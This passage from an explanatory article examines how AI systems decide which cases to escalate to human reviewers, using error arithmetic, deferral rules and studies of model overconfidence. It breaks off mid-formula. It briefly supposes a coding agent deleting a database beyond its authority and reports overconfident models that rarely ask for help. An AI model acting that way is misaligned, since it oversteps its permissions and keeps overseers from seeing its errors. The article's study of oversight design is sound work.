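# Exception routing in partly autonomous AI systems: how it fails and how failures are contained

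## What is exception routing, and which systems depend on it?

In exception routing, an automated system decides most cases itself and passes the rest to people. A routine case is one the system can decide acceptably without a person. An exception is a case that should go to a person because the automated decision would probably be wrong, would exceed the system's authority, or would do too much harm if it were wrong. The router is whatever decides whether each case goes to a person. It may be a written rule, a score with a cut-off, a second model or the AI's own request for help, and it has to decide before anyone has established the right answer.

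The idea is decades older than today's AI. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline to answer back to 1970. The US Postal Service has run a working version since 1994. Similar systems now assess taxes in Germany, check treatment requests under Medicare (the US public health insurance programme, mainly for older people) and let software agents run commands on a programmer's computer.

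### One letter's way through the system

The postal version is the easiest to follow. It has the four parts any such system needs: software that decides, a router, people who review, and a fallback for when neither the software nor the people produce an answer.

When a letter with a scrawled address reaches a processing facility, a robot takes an image of the address and tries to read it. If the reading succeeds, machines sort the letter as part of the automatic stream, which means all the cases that the system decides without a person. If the reading fails, the facility sends the image to the Remote Encoding Center in Salt Lake City, where it joins the review queue, the cases waiting for a person's decision. An employee called a keyer works out the address and types in codes that send the letter on to a carrier. Keyers process an average of 879 images an hour, or about four seconds each,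 according to NALC, the letter carriers' union.

Presumably, the keyer won't be able to read some envelopes either. The system then uses its fallback, which is whatever it does when neither the AI nor a person has given a usable decision in time. Doing nothing is also a fallback, even if nobody chose it. The choice of fallback matters much more for a car in moving traffic, which may have only seconds, than for a letter that can sit in a tray overnight.

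The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the router sends to people. The number of reviewers a system needs depends as much on its volume of cases as on this rate. According to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in the 1990s, so the escalation rate was above 50%. By 2024 they could read about 99%, which lowered the rate to about 1%, but the Salt Lake City center was still receiving about 2.3 million images a day and employing more than 730 people.

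The postal machinery reads the address and decides whether the reading is good enough to act on. Hendrickx and colleagues separate these two jobs formally. A predictor *h* gives an answer *h(x)* for a case *x*, and a rejector *r*, which is the router in exception routing, estimates whether that answer is safe to use. The combined system outputs *h(x)* if the rejector accepts it and a rejection symbol, ∅, if not.

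A router can keep some cases from ever reaching the AI, interrupt a task partway through, or act after the AI has finished. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI on when AI agents are fit to deploy, explains how this timing affects testing. If the router acts only after the AI has finished, testers can replay the same saved runs under as many routing rules as they like. If it interrupts partway through, each new rule changes what the AI does next, so testers have to run or simulate the task again.

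Systems also differ in how much information they give the reviewer. The keyer gets a picture. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) proposes that lawyers sorting documents for a court case receive the document, a trace of the AI's reasoning, the signal that triggered the escalation, and suggested classifications with confidence intervals.

### Four kinds of router

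Fixed rules are the easiest kind to inspect. WISeR is a Medicare scheme in which private companies check requests for certain treatments against Medicare's coverage criteria. The rules in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, require a licensed clinician to review every refusal. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that the Oklahoma contractor's AI can only approve requests, and any request it does not approve instantly goes to a clinician. The rule applies however confident the software is. It protects patients from refusals that no clinician has seen, but by itself does not guard against the software's mistaken approvals.

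A confidence threshold instead routes each decision by a score, which the AI provides or which is computed from its output. The threshold is the score at which the router switches from automatic handling to escalation. The research model in *VERA-8B* (2026), which looks for audit risks in companies' filings to the US securities regulator, handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically and left 52, or 16.8%, for manual review. Some systems score uncertainty, so cases with high scores go to people. The legal-discovery design does this, with a recommended starting threshold of 0.4 and monthly recalibration. The scores need not be accurate probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it is often enough for them to rank the cases correctly.

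A separate classifier is a second model that routes exceptions for the first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, the classifier checks riskier actions before they run, and the system brings in the user after repeated blocks.

The last kind is the AI's own request for help, as when a Waymo driverless taxi asks remote staff to confirm something about the scene around it. *ShopEase* (2026), a customer support framework, comes close to this. Its "Escalation Agent", an AI component, hands a query to a person when an automatic answer would be unsuitable. When the same model does the work and decides whether to ask for help, nothing else checks its reading of the situation, so a misreading can also keep it from asking.

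The four kinds differ in which exceptions they can catch. A confidence score helps only when the reason for calling in a person is that the decision is probably wrong. A coding agent might be confident and correct about how to delete a database it has no authority to delete. Written rules handle authority and cost more naturally, but only in situations somebody foresaw.

Real systems often combine different ways of routing exceptions. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to assess a return entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, according to the legal publisher Haufe's copy of the tax code. One such reason is a flag from the authorities' risk management system, after which an official must check the return by hand, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Taxpayers can supply another reason, and so do part of the routing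 themselves, by using a box on the return to enter facts that they think call for an official. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys discuss this box in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld* (roughly, "the free-text field as a tax trap").

### The two errors, and why they trade off

Every case is either routine or an exception, and the router either leaves it to the machine or sends it to a person, so there are four possible combinations.

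| | Handled automatically | Escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine case** | Correct routing | False escalation |
| **Exception** | Missed exception | Correct routing |

A false escalation is a routine case that the router sends to a person. It takes up reviewers' time and makes somebody wait. A missed exception is an exception that the router treats as routine, so no person sees it.

Both terms describe the routing, not the final decision. A missed exception is still a routing error when the AI happens to get the case right, because the case should have gone to a person. A correctly escalated case can also end badly if the reviewer makes the wrong decision.

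Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If a router escalates every case whose confidence score falls below the threshold, raising the threshold can move cases from the automatic stream to the review queue, but never the other way. Each exception that moves is one fewer missed exception, and each routine case that moves is one more false escalation. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

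Some invented figures show the shape of the problem. Let a system receive 1,000 cases, of which 100 are exceptions.

| Threshold | Missed exceptions | False escalations | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 90 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 300 | 39.5% |

The first increase in the threshold catches 20 more exceptions but adds 70 false escalations. The second catches only 15 more and adds 210. Real systems will have different numbers, and the number of false escalations per additional exception caught may not rise so steadily. But as long as some exceptions score higher than some routine cases, no threshold can eliminate both missed exceptions and false escalations. Where to set it depends on how the harm from a missed exception compares with the value of an hour of a reviewer's time, neither of which the score measures.

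Chatrath and colleagues put the relation into symbols. With *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold, the share of cases that the system handles automatically is *c(τ)* = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*), and the escalation rate is *e(τ)* = 1 − *c(τ)*. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

*R(τ)* = *c(τ)* · *a(τ)* + *e(τ)* · *a*ₕ*(τ)*

where *a* is the success rate among the cases that nobody reviews and *a*ₕ the success rate among those that people do. It is a weighted average, and the threshold sets the weights. The threshold also changes what is being averaged, since a stricter or looser router sends reviewers a different mix of cases, perhaps a harder one.

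A better score eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases in which the AI had to answer an audit question from a patient's medical record. Unaided, two of the systems answered 72.8% and 72.5% of cases correctly. For system and reviewers together to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. Chatrath and colleagues attribute such gaps between similarly accurate agents to differences in how well the router can pick out the cases that need a person. The calculation assumes a success rate for the reviewers, so the review percentages are less reliable than the comparison between the two systems.

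### What exception routing is not

Exception routing disappears at either end of the threshold's range, where a person decides or approves every case or the system handles every case automatically. Claude Code has offered both extremes, through approval of each command and a setting that skips every prompt, as well as an auto mode that falls between them. Auto mode is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

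These arrangements differ in whether a person sees the AI's mistakes. When a person approves every decision, someone sees each bad one, though that person may be tired or hurried. Full automation has no such check, and nobody should expect one. Under exception routing, a person sees only the cases that the router selects. An organisation can therefore say truthfully that its staff review every case the system flags as difficult, even though nobody reviews the difficult cases that the router classified as routine.

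Engineers also use "routing" to mean choosing which AI model should answer a query, usually to save money. That is a separate problem, because passing a hard query to a stronger model does not send it to a person.

Routers that choose between levels of human checking are more closely related to exception routing. Breast-screening software, for example, can assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two. Every case gets a human reader, so a trained person sees even the mammograms wrongly assigned to a single reading. Good results from such a scheme are therefore weak evidence for one in which some cases get no human reader.

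## Why can routing fail when the AI and the reviewers are both good?

An organisation can make many mistakes even when its AI is excellent at routine cases and its reviewers are excellent at exceptions. This happens when exceptions stay with the AI, which is often bad at them. That is one reason they count as exceptions, and reviewers can't correct cases that never reach them. The resulting damage can be calculated from a few rates with simple arithmetic.

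### Counting the wrong decisions

Take *N* cases, of which a share *p* are exceptions. The router misses a share *m* of the exceptions and falsely escalates a share *f* of the routine cases. The AI's error rate is *a* on exceptions and *b* on routine cases. The reviewers' error rate is *h* on everything they decide. (This *h* is a number, not the predictor *h(x)* of the formal definition above.)

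Of the *Np* exceptions, *Npm* stay with the AI, which gets *Npma* of them wrong. The other *Np*(1 − *m*) go to reviewers, who get a share *h* of them wrong. Routine cases split in the same way between the two, and adding up the four groups gives the expected number of wrong decisions:

*N* [ *p·m·a* + *p*(1 − *m*)·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f·h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)·*b* ]

In an example with invented numbers, an insurance office receives 10,000 claims a day, and 2% of them are exceptions. The router misses 20% of the exceptions and falsely escalates 5% of the routine claims. The AI gets 90% of exceptions wrong but only 0.1% of routine claims, and reviewers get 2% of their cases wrong.

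| Group | Claims a day | Who decides | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | 40 | AI | 90% | 36.0 |
| Correctly escalated exceptions | 160 | Reviewers | 2% | 3.2 |
| False escalations | 490 | Reviewers | 2% | 9.8 |
| Routine claims in the automatic stream | 9,310 | AI | 0.1% | 9.3 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 58.3 |

The office makes about 58 wrong decisions a day, and 36 of them come from just 40 claims.

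If the managers could halve only one error rate, they should choose the router's miss rate. Halving it would prevent about 18 wrong decisions a day, compared with about 5 for halving the AI's error rate on routine claims and about 6.5 for halving the reviewers' error rate. Even if the AI never erred on a routine claim and the reviewers never erred at all, the office would still make 36 wrong decisions a day, all on missed exceptions.

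Rearranging the formula separates the cost of bad routing from everything else:

*N* [ *p·h* + (1 − *p*)·*b* + *p·m*·(*a* − *h*) + (1 − *p*)·*f*·(*h* − *b*) ]

The terms without *m* or *f* give the errors that would remain with a perfect router, about 14 a day. The terms with *m* or *f* give the errors that misrouting adds, about 44 a day. Each missed exception adds 0.88 expected wrong decisions, because the AI errs 90% of the time and a reviewer would have erred 2% of the time. Each false escalation adds only 0.019, so about 46 of them add as many expected wrong decisions as one missed exception. False escalations also use up reviewers' time.

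These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI gets 90% of exceptions wrong. If it got only 10% wrong, halving the miss rate would prevent fewer than two wrong decisions a day, and the managers would do better to improve the reviewers or the AI. With the other numbers unchanged, the router is the best thing to fix as long as the AI gets more than about 35% of exceptions wrong. That seems likely where most exceptions are claims the AI can't handle, but less likely where most are claims that exceed its authority.

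There is some evidence that choosing which cases go to reviewers deserves as much attention as deciding the cases well. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. Giving the algorithm some of the images and doctors the rest brought the error rate down to about 3.5%, lower than either alone. The algorithm's errors were unevenly spread, with none on roughly 40% of the images and a rate far above its average on a small set. Part of the gain came from having more doctors look at each remaining image, rather than from better selection. Still, Raghu and colleagues thought it possible that better triage would now reduce errors more than better prediction would.

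### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

The claims office's automatic stream contains 9,350 decisions a day, of which about 45 are wrong, so it is 99.5% accurate. It would be 99.9% accurate if the router missed no exceptions, and still 98% accurate if the router missed all 200. Overall accuracy therefore differs by only about two percentage points between a perfect router and a useless one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that overall accuracy is an especially misleading measure of checks on software agents when most actions are benign.

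Testing the AI alone doesn't help much in judging the routing. If the office ran it on all 10,000 claims, it would get about 190 wrong and score 98.1%. That score includes its failures on exceptions but doesn't measure how many of them the router would catch. This is how the two medical-audit systems that Chatrath and colleagues compared could have almost the same accuracy but need very different amounts of review.

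Testing only the reviewers is even less useful. An inspector could recheck every claim in the review queue, find 13 mistakes in 650 decisions and correctly report that the reviewers are 98% accurate. The report would miss the day's 36 worst decisions, because those claims never reached the queue.

An experiment with language models found this gap between general competence and escalation. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 synthetic episodes in which they had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person. Two of the models chose an acceptable action in 91% of the episodes with complete and unambiguous information, but over the full test set one missed 97% of the escalations it should have made and the other missed 46%. A third model scored 97% on the clean episodes and still missed 32%. The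 models were small, and a single author rather than a panel of clinicians decided which actions were right, so these rates are not a reliable estimate for hospitals, but the identical 91% scores still didn't show which model would escalate more reliably.

Judging a router by accuracy can even lead a team to reject an improvement. Zheng and colleagues added a controller that could override a model's choice when it found warning signs in the text. For their largest model, this cut missed escalations from 32% to 24% but also lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. Under their chosen weighting, in which a missed escalation costs five times as much as an unnecessary one, the change was worth making. (The benefit for this model disappeared when they left out episodes with more than one acceptable action, so it may be fragile.)

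Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, defines a "silent error" as a wrong decision that takes effect without any signal to a reviewer. He proposes measuring "governability", or how reliably a system detects its own errors, separately from accuracy. In his test on 11 insurance appeals, his system made no silent errors and two rival systems made five and six. The concept is more useful than the test, because he picked the cases to expose faults that his system was designed to avoid, and it sent at least six of the 11 to a person. His results table lists two of its answers as wrong, and sending six randomly chosen appeals to a person would have caught both about a quarter of the time.

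A fairer test compares the router with other routers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies routing from a small AI model to a larger one, but its controls work just as well when cases go to a person. One control escalates the same number of cases at random, and another always routes correctly. If the claims office escalated 650 claims at random, it would make about 190 wrong decisions a day, no better than having no reviewers. The actual router reduces this to 58 and a perfect one would reduce it to 14, so the office's router is good but could still improve considerably.

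Pishehvar and colleagues also distinguish between predicting that the small model is wrong and predicting that escalation would fix the error. Both models get the hardest questions wrong, so escalating those questions costs money without improving the answers. On a set of school maths problems, problem difficulty predicted which escalations would help with a score of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claims router could fail in the same way if it became very good at finding claims that the AI gets wrong and reviewers can't settle either.

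### The switch in a standby system

Reliability engineers are familiar with this kind of failure. A company may keep a standby server in case the main one breaks down, but the standby is only useful if something detects the breakdown and makes the switch. Engineers call the weakness of that step imperfect fault coverage. According to *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, the field has recognised the concept since 1969, and an undetected fault can spread and bring down a whole system despite adequate backups. Levitin, Ng and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage* that adding more backups can raise reliability only up to a limit.

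In the claims office, the reviewers are the standby and the router is the switch. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, the office would still make about 45 wrong decisions a day. Chatrath and colleagues suggest calculating the worst review performance at which a system still meets its target. The office can keep wrong decisions to at most 70 a day if its reviewers err on no more than 3.8% of their cases, but it can't keep them to 40 even with perfect reviewers.

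Routing errors are, if anything, harder to detect than server crashes. A crashed server usually stops responding, while a wrongly approved claim looks much like a rightly approved one.

Exception routing usually gives each case to either the AI or a reviewer, so it loses the benefit of having both check it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) calculates that benefit. If a person spots 80% of hazards, an AI spots 70%, and their errors are independent, they both miss only 6%. Radpour is right that testing the AI alone misjudges the combination, but the 6% figure holds only if both check the same case. In the claims office, a missed exception has a 90% chance of a wrong decision. If a reviewer with an independent 2% error rate had also checked it, and had caught the AI's mistake whenever they judged the claim correctly, the chance would have been 1.8%.

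So safety engineers examine the connection between people and machines as well as the parts. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed alarms together with the operators who respond to them. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) proposed a method for finding failures in this connection at the design stage. An analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, marks every point where information passes between them, lists how each exchange could go wrong, and traces the causes and effects through the rest of the diagram. In their invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendations are too hard to understand in time, the controller may start to ignore them all, or follow them without understanding them.

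One question Larwood and colleagues ask of each exchange is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They mention a light that is green above 50% and red otherwise, and a router with a threshold works the same way. Two almost identical claims can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and get entirely different treatment, even if the AI gives both the same answer, and only the router is at fault. The method can overlook missed exceptions, because it starts from the points where information passes from one side to the other, and nothing passes when an exception is missed. An analyst would have to remember to list silence as a way for the exchange to fail.

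### Is this just classification error?

A sceptic could argue that routing errors are just classification errors under a new name. A router sorts cases into two classes, so a missed exception is a false negative and a false escalation is a false positive. Machine learning has good tools for both, so on this view there is no reason to treat routing as a separate failure point.

The objection is mathematically sound. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train one model whose classes are the possible answers plus deferring to an expert. The training penalises the AI's mistakes when it answers and the expert's mistakes when it defers. If one team builds a system this way, using records of the expert's decisions, and tests it as a whole, routing errors are classification errors and there is little to gain from treating them separately.

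But the extra class is an unusual one. Whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on who else might look at it. Whether to defer does. In Mozannar and Sontag's analysis, the best rule is to defer case *x* whenever

Pr(expert is right | *x*) ≥ the AI's highest probability for any answer to *x*

when those probabilities are accurate. If the office replaces its reviewers or updates its AI, some claims should change sides even though nothing about them has changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with the case where the expert's accuracy changes over time. It follows that the router needs training and test data of its own, including records of how well reviewers decide the same cases as the AI. An office could have millions of correctly labelled claims and none of those records.

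The AI that performs best on its own is also not always the best one to pair with reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert gets every case in the larger group right. The AI can only separate the possible answers with a straight line, which works for the smaller group but not for the larger one. If it is trained on all the cases, it will probably draw a compromise line that works for neither group. The best arrangement is an AI that ignores the larger group and a router that sends that group to the expert. This AI would score badly on accuracy over all cases, so a team that chose its AI by that measure would reject it.

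Developers don't have to train the AI and the router together. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives the best deferral rule for an AI that has already been trained. An organisation can use this to improve its router without changing the AI, though a different AI might have worked better with the router.

The remedies also differ in practice. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about trips and check-ins. Some safety-sensitive problems needed escalation even though a help article existed, so the developers updated the routing policy rather than only changing the component that writes the replies. The controller in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did not change the underlying models. Its keyword detectors recognised every trigger phrase in a set but none of the paraphrases that replaced them, which shows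 why a router needs its own tests.

The sceptic's point is stronger for systems in which someone may still check the cases that the router leaves alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The AI flags cases that may contain payment errors, and unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review. When the AI detects every error that it could find, 27 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target, compared with 25 when detection is poorer. When reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors that the AI flags, 24 reach it. These differences are small and come from a simulation, but there is a convincing reason for them. A missed flag does less harm because an ordinary review may still find the error, while flagged cases get no second review.

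### Where the formula is too simple

The formula is exact if we measure each error rate within its own group of cases. Problems arise when we change one rate and assume the others stay the same, as the claims-office comparison does.

Halving the miss rate prevented 18 wrong decisions because nothing else changed. A better router might halve misses without changing anything else, but a stricter threshold usually can't. Suppose the office halves its misses by escalating more claims, and false escalations rise from 5% to 15% of routine claims. The office then makes about 59 wrong decisions a day, one more than before, and the review queue grows from 650 claims to 1,650.

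The least realistic assumption is probably the constant *h*. Reviewers are unlikely to be as accurate on exceptions as on routine claims. If they got 20% of exceptions wrong, the office would make about 87 wrong decisions a day, and halving the miss rate would prevent 14 wrong decisions a day instead of 18. Routing can also change how people judge cases. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models a person who uses one standard of evidence for cases an automated detector flags and another for cases it doesn't. Changing the threshold can change *h* too, because it changes the mix of cases that reviewers receive.

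The AI's and the reviewers' errors also aren't independent. Radpour considers human-AI systems most dangerous when human and AI errors are correlated, as when people accept the AI's wrong answers uncritically. If the reviewers in the claims office approved whatever the AI suggested, they would get 144 of the 160 escalated exceptions wrong. The office would make about 190 wrong decisions a day, the same as with no reviewers, even though its router worked as before.

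The AI and the router can also err on the same claims, particularly when the router relies on the AI's own confidence. The exceptions that stay in the automatic stream may then be those on which the AI is most confidently wrong. Similar claims tend to be misrouted together, because one gap in a rule can misroute every claim of a certain kind. This doesn't change the expected total, but an average of 36 wrong decisions a day from missed exceptions could mean months with almost none and then a day with thousands.

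## Why do routers miss the cases that most need a person?

When a claim arrives, the router has to estimate from the available information whether the AI will decide it correctly, whether a reviewer would do better, or both. If its estimates are wrong in the same way for a whole kind of case, it misses that kind of case every time.

### Chow's rule

The classic routing rule, which goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, weighs the chance of an error against the price of a review. Let *k* be the cost of one review divided by the cost of one wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs the claims office $500 and a review costs $25, *k* is 0.05. Chow's rule sends case *x* to a person when

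1 − max Pr(*y* | *x*) > *k*

Here Pr(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer, given the information the system has about the case, and the maximum is over all possible answers. If the AI gives the most probable answer, the left side is its chance of being wrong, which is also the expected number of wrong decisions from leaving the case with the AI. The penalty for sending the case to a person is *k*, measured in the same unit. The rule picks the option with the lower value.

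With two possible answers and *k* = 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and escalates everything in between. The exact probability within each range doesn't matter, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes". This helps because deep neural networks have trouble estimating these probabilities, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes. But an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold can make the system answer a case it should have escalated.

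### Selective risk and coverage

To test such a rule, researchers look at coverage, which is the share of cases the AI keeps (*c(τ)* in the earlier notation), and at selective risk, which is its error rate on them:

*risk(τ)* = Pr(AI is wrong | *s* ≥ *τ*) = 1 − *a(τ)*

with *s*, *τ* and *a(τ)* standing, as before, for the score, the threshold and the success rate among unreviewed cases. If the score is any good, selective risk falls as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks.

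*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives three points on such a curve for a small language model tested on 1,218 prompts.

| Coverage | Answers accepted unchecked | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.31% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.56% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

Reviewing the 243 least confident answers, a fifth of the total, would catch 64 of the 89 errors, a good result for that many reviews. The model was fairly confident in the other 25 wrong answers. To catch those too, people would have to review 791 answers, which lowers coverage to 35%. The finding that no errors remained at that coverage comes from one test set and has no margin of error.

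A weaker score lets more wrong answers through. *HARISSA* (2026), which adds self-checks to language models that run on local hardware, deferred 8.7% of the questions in a medical exam set, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. That is nearly four times what random deferral would remove, but about two-thirds of the wrong answers still got through. On a set of reasoning tasks with 10% of questions deferred, wrong answers remained on 4.9% of questions when a trained probe ranked the answers, and on 7.6% when the ranking used the likelihood of the generated text.

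### Comparing the AI with the person

Chow's rule charges the same price for every review, as if it made no difference who reviews the case or how hard it is. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write the quantity to minimise as an average over all cases. With a review cost *k* included, it is

*L* = E[ **1**{*r* = 0} · **1**{AI is wrong} + **1**{*r* = 1} · (**1**{person is wrong} + *k*) ]

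E stands for the average, *r* is 1 if the router escalates the case and 0 if it doesn't, and each **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Now let *q*ₐ(*x*) be the AI's chance of being right on case *x* and *q*ₕ(*x*) the person's. Keeping the case costs 1 − *q*ₐ(*x*) on average, and escalating it costs 1 − *q*ₕ(*x*) + *k*. So the router should escalate when

*q*ₕ(*x*) − *q*ₐ(*x*) > *k*

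If the person is always right, *q*ₕ(*x*) is 1 and this reduces to Chow's rule. If reviews are free, it reduces to the comparison that Mozannar and Sontag derived.

If *k* = 0.1 and the AI is 70% likely to get a claim right, Chow's rule escalates the claim because the AI's 30% chance of error is more than 10%. But if the reviewer is only 60% likely to get it right, then among 100 such claims the reviewer would get 40 wrong and the AI 30. The office would pay for 100 reviews and end up with ten more mistakes, so low confidence alone is a poor reason to escalate.

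This happens with real people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, picked out the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got 37.7% of the test questions in this group right, and people working without help got 28.4%. (They were lay people recruited online, so experts might have reversed the result.)

In the opposite case, the AI reports 95% confidence on a claim from a subgroup in which it is right only 55% of the time, while the reviewer would be right 90% of the time. The true gap is 35 percentage points, so the claim should go to the reviewer. Chow's rule leaves it with the AI because the reported chance of error is only 5%. The learning-to-defer rule does the same because the reviewer's 90% is below the reported 95%. A better formula would not help, because the reported confidence is wrong. The AI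 gets 45 of every 100 such claims wrong, instead of the reviewer's 10.

The office might not notice even if it checked its confidence scores. Scores are calibrated if the AI is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 95%, 80% of those it scores at 80%, and so on. Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 95%, and 40 of them belong to the bad subgroup. The AI gets 18 of those 40 wrong and 32 of the other 960. That makes 50 errors in 1,000, so the scores are calibrated on average even though the office misses 40 exceptions.

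### What a perfect reviewer hides

Some studies avoid estimating *q*ₕ by treating the reviewer as infallible. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, assume an expert who answers every question instantly and correctly. They gave 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark to three reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and escalated the problems with the longest working. For Qwen3, escalating 7.5% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. Escalating 20% raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 94% to 97%, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5%. Escalation produced no gain for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that the way OpenAI optimises the model's working makes its length less informative. A router that depends on length could therefore fail when its owner switches models.

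The benefit of escalation in the Qwen3 result shrinks if the expert makes mistakes. The model got about 14 of the 500 problems wrong. Escalation would send about 38 problems to the expert and leave about 5 errors among the rest, so the model must have got about 9 of the 38 wrong and 29 right. An expert who solved 80% of the 38 would make about 8 errors, bringing the total to about 13, only one fewer than the model makes alone. If the expert solved less than about 76%, the office would do better to leave everything to the model. Reaching 76% would not be easy, since these are the hardest of a set of hard problems. Zellinger and Thomson say that the expert's error rate on the difficult questions is the one to minimise.

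The HARISSA figure has a similar gap because it counts the wrong answers sent to a person, whether or not the person would correct them.

### Overconfidence

An overconfident AI rarely requests help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had language models predict which tasks they could solve, and all of them were overconfident. They remained overconfident partway through multi-step tasks and after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so with experience. Predictions improved with general ability among Claude models, but not among GPT or Llama models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact pattern may have changed.

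Telling a model how costly mistakes are may not be enough either. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), stated costs affected a model's decisions to escalate only when it used extended thinking.

Routing depends less on a model's average confidence than on whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and report its confidence each time. All their confidence measures scored about 0.5 on three sets of questions about spotting deception, so the router had no usable signal on the questions most like real oversight of AI.

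Recalibration doesn't solve this because it usually changes the cases' scores but not their order. A wrong answer that ranked above a right one then still ranks above it.

### The few cases where people beat the AI

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a router could use confidence to identify the questions that people should answer. They collected answers from more than 420 people, set the routing thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 952. The AI answered 68.9% of these correctly, while the majority answer of the human raters was correct on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the majority right on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added at most about nine percentage points. The best router added 0.4 points, too small a gain for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

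People and AI were much more evenly matched in a larger study. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions on eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Groups of three people got 62.5% right by plurality vote and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. The accuracy of the combination is

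Pr(AI right) + Pr(escalated, person right, AI wrong) − Pr(escalated, person wrong, AI right)

Escalating 100 questions at random would fix about 13 mistakes and introduce about 15 new ones. A perfect router would escalate only the questions where escalation fixes a mistake, and would reach 78.0% accuracy.

None of the practical routers came close. Across 260 combinations of task set, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with AI, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better overall. Even that result favors the routers, because Shi and colleagues counted, for each combination, the routing policy that did best on the test questions. The confidence scores did predict the AI's errors somewhat, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. But as Pishehvar and colleagues noted, predicting the AI's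 errors is different from predicting where escalation would help.

Both studies used lay raters, so they are weak evidence about radiologists or claims specialists. Professionals might correctly answer more of the questions the AI gets wrong. There would then be more cases worth sending to a person, but the router would still have to identify them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibration holds only for the mix of cases used to measure it. In the claims example, the bad subgroup made up 40 of the 1,000 claims with a score of 95%. Suppose these are claims on a new type of policy that sells well, and they grow to 400 of every 1,000. The AI hasn't changed and still reports 95%, but now it gets about 200 of the 1,000 wrong.

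*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) lists seasonal patterns and biased samples among the causes of such shifts. Its running example is content moderation on a social network, where the rules change often and the same message can be acceptable one month and not the next.

One defence is to force escalation of unfamiliar inputs, whatever the AI's confidence. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, write this as a constraint:

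Pr_out(*r* = 0) ≤ *δ*

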